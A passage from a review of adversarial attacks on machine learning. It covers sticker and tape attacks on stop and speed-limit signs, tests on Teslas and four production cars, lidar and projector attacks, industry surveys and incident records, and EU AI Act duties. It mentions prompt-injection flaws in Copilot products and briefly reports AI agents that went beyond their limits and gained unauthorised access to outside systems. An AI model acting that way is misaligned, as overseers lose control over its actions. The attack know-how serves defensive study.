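Eykholt and colleagues photographed their altered stop signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove past at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. They used two classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other on German signs, with American stop signs added to the German set because the researchers had no German ones to test. They designed the attack to make the first classifier label the stop sign as a speed limit of 45 and the second label it as a speed limit of 80.

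| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, driving past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with faint changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | |
| Black and white blocks | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary pictures were all taken from within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the sign, so a car that needs 20 metres to stop from 35 mph would already be too close to stop before reaching it. The drive-by test started far enough away, but at 20 mph a car needs only about 7 metres to stop.

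Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that changes in distance and angle would defeat such attacks on a moving car. They altered pictures of stop signs with FGSM and two other digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was like viewing a real sign from a few metres away. For an iterative attack on the detector YOLO, 32% of the pictures that had fooled it in digital form no longer did so at 0.5 metres, and 86% no longer did so at 1.5 metres.

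The evidence was weaker than the title suggested. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints, so the attack had few detections to prevent. FGSM pictures made against a sign classifier worked better from further away, with the attack failing on 70% of them at 0.5 metres and only 22% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser patterns that the attack on the classifier produced. Each pattern therefore worked best at a particular distance, and these attacks had optimised each pattern for a single view. Eykholt and colleagues answered the objection for classifiers with patterns optimised over many views.

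In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos of altered stop signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the attack's earlier success against classifiers to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws is usually slightly off, so the pattern appears in a different place in the box each time.

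When Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the pictures at random, the black and white blocks still produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Careful cropping had accounted for only part of the attack's success.

By December 2017 both groups had fooled detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled them with physical objects as well as digital images, but needed large perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues extended their sticker attack to YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). In the fuller tests of *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), YOLO v2 missed a stop sign bearing two rectangular stickers in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Those rates include any frames in which it would also have missed the unaltered sign.

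### The tests that did involve Teslas

In a case study headed "Tesla Autopilot Attack", Ahmed and colleagues say that researchers in 2017 put adversarial stickers on road signs and made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, mistake a stop sign for a yield sign or ignore it. Ahmed and colleagues appear to mean the work of Eykholt and colleagues, who didn't test a Tesla or any other car's own recognition system, since the car in their drive-by test only carried the phone.

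Others have made the same mistake. CBS News reported that the stickers had fooled a self-driving car. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a scholarly review, went further, claiming that the sign could confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint". Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), however, correctly described the target as a computer vision system.

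*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a real Tesla that used markings on the road. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line by blurring it, but the car still recognised it easily, according to IFLScience's *Hackers Make Tesla Autopilot Swerve Into Oncoming Traffic Using Just Stickers*. They then put three stickers on the road to suggest a lane that didn't exist, and the car moved into the lane for oncoming traffic. The laboratory's announcement doesn't give the car's speed or how many attempts it took.

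Tesla replied that this wasn't a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. Whether the driver can override it in time depends on how fast they react, as the OpenPilot simulations showed.

Tencent Keen Security Lab also started the automatic wipers by displaying a picture on a television in front of the windscreen. In a third demonstration, it steered a Model S with a gamepad, but only after breaking into the car's computer by ordinary hacking. Tesla said it had already fixed the main weakness used in the steering demonstration.

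The following year, McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested Teslas with a road sign. The security company's researchers had begun with stop signs and a webcam, but switched to speed limit signs because, they wrote, cars didn't yet use stop signs for anything like automatic braking. They tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system. Four computed stickers made the Model X read a 35 mph sign as 85.

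The researchers then removed stickers to find out how few they needed. One strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, was enough to fool the car by extending the middle bar of the 3. If the driver double-tapped a lever to turn on cruise control at the detected speed, the car began accelerating towards the false limit of 85 mph. The testers braked well before it reached that speed.

CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding* quotes Mobileye's objection that the test wasn't an adversarial attack because the altered sign could also confuse a human. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the tape. Misreading 35 as 85 is dangerous to a driver whatever the cause, but Mobileye has a point about the method. The tape worked without any optimisation, so the test shows that the camera misread a defaced 3, but it is much weaker evidence that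 a computed perturbation can transfer to a production car.

McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and couldn't fool it, though the company calls that testing very limited. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and didn't seem to recognise traffic signs.

There is better evidence that computed signs can fool a production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the system's model, consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. It claims to be the first successful physical attack on such a system. Because the result comes from one car, it is weak evidence of how other production cars would respond.

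### Four production cars on a rooftop

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four production cars. The four were among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. The team agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four it tested. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier simulated stop sign tests.

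Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already transferred between research models in physical tests. These were RP2, the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' stickers; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. No code had been published for any of the three, so Wang's team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack against two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign.

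The tests took place on top of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond its normal detection range, and drove past at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only once they were halfway past the sign, so the testers checked the display for speed-limit signs at that moment.

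| Car | Sign | Altered versions tried | Versions that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |

The two successful versions were RP2 computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLO v5. Each worked in all three of its runs, and the other 28 combinations failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

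Those earlier rates also poorly predicted how individual attacks would perform. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests, yet one version reliably hid a stop sign from C2. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time and had fooled an unidentified production car, but it failed on all four cars here. Wang and colleagues don't know why C2's stop sign recognition was so vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or hadn't yet adopted newer detector designs.

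With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. But none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, and mixed results would have been common if many of the attacks worked about half the time. More runs would have been hard to arrange. Testing one car already took over two hours, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten, during which the sunlight would change.

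They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### How a stored sign changes the result

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs they had already detected. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Cars C2, C3 and C4 reacted as if the sign were still there in every trial, even after 60 seconds. C1 never did. The trackers that link detections between frames usually keep an object for no more than three seconds, but these three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

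The car stores a sign after one successful detection anywhere on the approach, which makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to plant. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it hides a real sign at all five only 3% of the time, but makes a false sign appear at least once 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let d be the distance from which the detector normally finds a sign, split into n equal stretches, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate over the frames in stretch i. The car travels at speed v and needs to see a sign for time t to store it, so it has k = d/(nvt) chances per stretch. Then

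chance of hiding a sign = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

chance of planting a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

The researchers printed the attacks and tested them outdoors on research detectors to which they had white-box access. They applied the hiding formula for speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Hiding attack | Detector | Average over frames | After allowing for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
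| SIB | YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When Wang and colleagues tried the same attacks on six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. A version of SIB that plants false stop signs had a far higher estimated success rate, 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% on the other detectors. They didn't test false signs on the production cars, so these figures are only predictions about the attack that storage makes easier.

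The formula probably overstates how well storage protects a fast car. RP2 hid the sign in at least 99.9% of frames from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames from between 5 and 10 metres. A car that first detects the sign at 10 metres will store and display it, so the formula counts the attack as a failure. But a car travelling at 35 mph would by then be too close to stop in time, which is why a car in the earlier simulations ran the sign.

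The formula also suggests that the rooftop tests were unusually hard on the attacker, because a car at 5 mph has seven times as many chances to detect the sign as a car at 35 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, and the sign comes into view at 30 metres, the car has about 13 chances at 5 mph and 2 at 35 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 35 mph. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the formula assumes that the chances are independent and real ones aren't.

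Storage also can't fully explain the rooftop results. C1 resisted all six attacks without storing signs, while C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did store them. Poor transfer from research models to the cars' own detectors seems at least as likely a reason. Wang and colleagues call storage one potential major factor, and tests on four cars can't support a much stronger claim.

### Lidar, projected light and stereo cameras

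An attacker can also interfere with what a sensor measures. A lidar sensor measures distance by timing a laser pulse to a surface and back, and an attacker can create a false echo by firing another laser at the sensor. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds and the pulse covers the distance twice, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds early makes a surface seem 15 metres closer. To create a convincing object, the attacker has to match the sensor's timing and keep a beam on it while the car moves, which takes far more equipment and skill than putting up a poster. Wang and colleagues classify this spoofing as an attack on the sensor, and sign attacks as attacks on the algorithm that processes the sensor's data.

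A tape attack needs less equipment but more access to the car. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes one that researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular tape over a car's lidar or camera. The researchers call this a perspective-shift attack, so the tape presumably changes where objects appear to be. The attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors are on the outside and few owners check them for tape. Laskov's summary gives no ranges, speeds or success rates.

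*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) had already proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera, so that an attacker wouldn't have to alter each object. Such a sticker affects only one car, but it does so on every road until somebody removes it, whereas a sticker on a road sign can affect every passing car for a few seconds.

Projected light leaves nothing behind when the attacker switches it off. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, points to a survey by Gupta and Passerone that covers using a flashlight to make a 30 km/h speed limit read as 80. Daylight makes this harder. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their rooftop. A 3,000-lumen projector that lights one square metre adds 3,000 lux, about a tenth as much, so this kind of attack is likely to work much better at dusk or at night.

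Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities used a projector against stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. The nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the two pictures:

distance = (focal length × gap between the lenses) ÷ shift

If a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.12 metres apart, a car 20 metres ahead shifts by 6 pixels between its two images. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 10 pixels and place the car 12 metres away, or measure a shift of 2 pixels and place it 60 metres away.

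The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind the vehicle underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern was sufficient. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested their defences both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

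The announcement doesn't give the distance, the speed or how often the attack worked, and the researchers aren't due to present the study until November 2026. The physical explanation is still convincing. The effect doesn't require an attacker, since repeated patterns also occur naturally, and Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says an ordinary fence could cause it. For conventional software, the team's defence recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong match. For AI systems, the team changed the models themselves to remove the cause, rather than just training them on more examples of stripes.

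### What real cars add and where the tests fall short

A simulator can't reveal a feature that its developers don't know about. The simulated car in the earlier stop sign tests discarded a sign after a few missed detections, but three of the four production cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute. Wang and colleagues discovered this only by driving the cars. A physical test also includes the printer, the camera and real sunlight, which a simulator can only approximate.

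The tests on production cars cover very few vehicles, and safety limits what they can try. Wang and colleagues drove at walking pace and recorded whether an icon appeared. McAfee's testers braked before the car reached the false speed limit. Neither team could let a car run a stop sign in traffic, so researchers still have to rely on simulation or guesses about the driver to judge whether a wrong reading would lead to an accident.

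Test results can also become outdated if a manufacturer changes the car's software. McAfee's attack worked on one generation of camera but apparently not on a later one. Wang and colleagues don't name C2's model or software version, so other researchers can't check whether the two successful signs still work, and C2's owners can't find out whether their car is affected.

Combining the two kinds of test would help. The earlier stop sign study did this for research detectors by putting detection rates from a real road into a simulator. This is difficult with a production car because its dashboard shows only the final result, so the experimenter can't tell which frames the detector missed.

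## What surveys and incident records show about harm

Surveys and incident records provide better evidence of real-world attacks than experiments do, since an attack that works on a test car may never have been used against another driver. However, these sources mix malicious attacks with researchers' demonstrations on real products and with accidents.

### Accidents without an attacker

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the danger of adversarial attacks with two case studies. The first is a supposed attack on Tesla's Autopilot, but no Tesla was involved. The second is incident 640 in the AI Incident Database, in which Waymo's driverless cars twice collided with a towed pickup truck that stuck out at an angle across a traffic lane in December 2023.

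Ahmed and colleagues trace the collisions to the perception system and argue that adversarial attacks could greatly increase such risks. They don't suggest that anyone towed the truck that way to confuse a Waymo. The incident shows that an unusual scene can make a car's perception fail, but it isn't evidence that attackers have tried to cause such failures. A software update for badly towed vehicles should make this kind of accident rarer, but an attacker would look for a way around the update.

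*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These don't count as adversarial attacks either, because the threat came from the AI rather than from an outsider attacking it.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. They asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Poisoning got 10 votes, model stealing 6, adversarial examples 2 and physical adversarial examples none. The researchers suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones.

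These interviews measured concern about attacks rather than harm from them. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". The paper's figures also need some caution. The votes add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack, and the paper gives the number of organisations without suitable security tools as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another.

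In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) report that 24 of 139 practitioners (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Most of the incidents these practitioners described had no clear connection to adversarial machine learning.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach or improper access to data | 6 |
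| Another ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning, and some of those cases are doubtful. Three replies concerned evasion. In two of them, image-recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two replies concerned poisoning. One was vague, and the other described a partner company's employees who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The job seekers and the labellers clearly acted on purpose, and their methods did not require computing gradients.

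Asked about membership inference, another respondent described users who tried different comments to learn what would trigger an abuse filter, then shared what they found. This is black-box evasion by hand, but it isn't among the five. The sample may also lean towards people interested in the subject, since the researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for ART.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what people outside their companies could access, to find out how many systems outsiders could attack.

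| Attack | Respondents whose system gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
| White-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Backdoor through the training data | 4.7% |
| Black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Extraction | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |

An attack might still fail even if the attacker has access. Many respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, while others set no limit. SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries against ResNet-50, and between 17% and 24% of respondents reported limits that would have allowed that many. But many respondents' models took far fewer input values than ResNet-50 does, so an attack on them might need fewer queries.

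The low figure for backdoors covers only direct access to the training data. Almost half the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already contain backdoors. Some also collected much of their data from public sources, where an attacker could plant examples. According to the 2023 survey, the real threat may be higher than its figures show, because practitioners can report only the channels they know about.

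Newer surveys don't necessarily have more precise questions. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a question about whether respondents have encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project. This is broad enough that someone whose training data leaked through a stolen password could reasonably answer yes.

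### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised adversarial defences. Before presenting their evidence at a conference in February 2023, they searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

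They also examined data from a cybersecurity company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the remaining pages, the researchers found decades-old tricks, which Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) list in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

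This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The researchers saw only pages that the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any attack that made it confidently accept a phishing page. Early FGSM experiments on handwritten digits showed that gradient attacks can produce confident mistakes.

The economic part of the argument is stronger. An attacker will usually choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, and the number of queries is a poor measure of either. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution. The team in third place used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences.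 Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own work.

A deployed model is also rarely the only defence. Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other methods in several layers, and it doesn't return a result immediately. An attacker who can't tell which change to a message affected the result will struggle to run a method such as SimBA.

Operators can also watch for the near-identical queries that such attacks produce. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues used ART to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with and without Blacklight, a detector that compares each query with the previous 50. Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials without Blacklight, but in only 13 did it succeed before Blacklight detected it.

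PGD succeeded in only 7 trials, down from 100, but that result is weaker evidence about real attacks. An attacker with the gradients PGD needs would probably have a copy of the model and could run the attack privately, with no queries for the operator to see. Attackers could also hide their queries among ordinary ones. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues report that this works almost every time if the attacker sends enough unrelated pictures between the attack queries, though it makes the attack slower and more expensive.

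Models need to be robust even if real attackers never compute a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could use random search instead, much as SimBA and Square Attack do. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) regards simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical threat. It repeats the earlier finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system.

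The lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a victim may not notice an attack, recognise its cause or choose to report it. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, say that AI security incident reporting still lacks practical standards. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 incidents. Published reports often left out crucial information about the company and its AI system, which made the attackers' motives hard to study.

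Suppose each attack has a 1% chance that someone will notice it, identify the cause and publish a report. After 100 attacks, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports. After 500, the chance would be less than 1%. The absence of reports is therefore better evidence that attacks are uncommon than that they never happen. It is also more informative about some harms than others, because a car crash brings investigators, who might find a patch still stuck to the sign, while a company may never learn that a customer has copied its model. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

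### Recorded cases by family

The main public records cover different kinds of cases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database as a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The case studies in ATLAS include real-world attacks and tests by "red teams", security staff or researchers who play the attacker. The CVE catalogue lists known flaws in products, each with an identifying number.

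| Record | What it contains | What an entry may lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reported failures, including discrimination and misinformation | An attacker |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks by criminals, researchers and red teams | A victim |
| CVE catalogue | Security flaws | Any use of the flaw outside a test |

Adding up entries from all three would therefore give a meaningless total. The AI Incident Database also includes only failures that someone noticed and submitted, so it probably over-represents events that reached the press.

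Spammers have been evading filters since before neural networks were common, and this is still the best-established malicious use of evasion attacks. The phishing pages with blurred logos and misspelled words are also attempts to evade detection. Of the four ATLAS cases that Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues discuss, only one was malicious.

In 2018, two fraudsters in China used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike videos of faces. They fed the videos into a facial-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed the phone's camera. They were then able to create false identities for a shell company, which issued fake tax invoices. The attack counts as evasion because the fraudsters altered the input to make the system accept a false identity, but Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues describe it as closer to brute force than to the attacks in research papers.

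The other three cases were the work of researchers:

- Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was including its spam model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails. The researchers sent a large number of emails, trained a substitute on the outputs and used it to design messages that evaded the real model.
- Kaspersky attacked its own malware detector. Its researchers uploaded descriptions of files, recorded whether the detector called each one malicious, and trained a substitute that helped them evade it.
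- SpiderSilk found source code and passwords belonging to Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, on a badly configured server. An attacker could have used them to obtain the model and prepare an evasion attack.

The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases show that attacks using substitute models work both in the laboratory and against commercial products. The Clearview case was an ordinary data leak, and the case study describes an attack on the model only as a possibility.

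**Poisoning.** The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016, within a day of its launch, after users got it to post offensive messages. Kumar and colleagues think Tay may be why so many organisations fear poisoning. A financial technology company they interviewed worried about getting inappropriate recommendations in the same way. Tay is an imperfect example because users had simply told it to repeat some of the messages. The labellers who sabotaged their work are a clearer example, but they are known only from an anonymous survey reply that gives no estimate of the cost.

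AI laboratories alleged in 2025 and 2026 that competitors had run extraction campaigns to copy their language models. If the allegations are true, the commercial losses could be large. But the accusers hold the query logs and have an interest in the outcome, and they would find it hard to prove how a competitor used their models' answers. Two models can also give similar answers because their developers trained them on similar text, so similarity alone does not prove copying.

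None of the five machine-learning attacks in the 2022 survey was an inference attack. Six respondents reported data breaches or improper access, but an attacker who can copy records directly does not need to infer them from a model.

**Prompt injection.** Pustozerova and colleagues list several AI-agent flaws that have CVE numbers. EchoLeak and ShareLeak concerned the data that Microsoft's Copilot products use, and another flaw concerned the tools available to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Because these flaws are in products that people use, they are stronger evidence of danger than laboratory tests on models. But a CVE number doesn't show that a criminal used the flaw or that a customer lost anything.

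Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers increasingly target AI agents, but that research on AI security has so far found relatively few documented operational incidents. Both could be true if attacks are increasing from a low base. Pustozerova and colleagues also say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to attacks optimised against a particular model. Prompt injection may change this, because it often takes no more skill than writing a convincing email.

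### Harms to businesses

Ahmed and colleagues list the harms that adversarial attacks could cause to businesses, including fraud, data breaches, lost customers, bad publicity, fines and the loss of licences. They give no frequencies or amounts. In one of their examples, a cyberattack on a bank transfers money and steals customer data, which a hacker could do without attacking a model.

| Field | Harm that Ahmed and colleagues list | Closest case in these surveys and records |
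|---|---|---|
| Driving | Accidents | Two survey replies about recognition errors, which the respondents doubted were intentional; the Waymo collisions, with no known attacker |
| Medicine | Misdiagnosis and wrong treatment | None among the five attacks in the 2022 survey |
| Finance | Fraud, identity theft and market manipulation | The fake tax invoices in China |

The surveys and case studies discussed here therefore contain no confirmed malicious attack on a car's perception or on a medical model. Healthcare was the largest industry group in the 2022 survey, but its 18 respondents are far too few to rule out rare attacks. An attack could also go unnoticed, because a doctor who received a wrong result might reasonably blame the model rather than an attacker.

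Finance has a real case of fraud, though it involved a government tax system rather than a bank or a market. The fraudsters could sell or use fake invoices, whereas someone who makes a stranger's car misread a sign gains nothing obvious. Adversarial attacks are therefore more likely to be used for fraud than to cause road accidents, although vandals or people who want to hurt someone could still use them that way.

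### Legal duties

A company can face legal consequences for a weak model even if attacks are rare. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address "where appropriate". The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues calls this qualification crucial because outsiders' access varies widely between systems. A company that lets nobody else touch its training data might argue that it needs few measures against poisoning, but this argument would be weaker if it had fine-tuned a downloaded model.

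Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate, so a good score under AutoAttack wouldn't by itself prove compliance. Under Article 99, a provider that fails to meet its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

These requirements don't apply yet. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. A fracture classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall into the second group.

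The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, starts earlier, on 2 August 2026. It could eventually improve the records, but it covers only serious harm, so an attack that a doctor or driver noticed in time might go unreported. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually and nobody notices until later.

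Article 15 mostly doesn't apply to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval rules, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules. The main cybersecurity rule for vehicles is UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires carmakers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, but doesn't set a minimum score for recognising altered road signs. Carmakers must also report new cyberattacks to the approval authority at least once a year, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish those reports.
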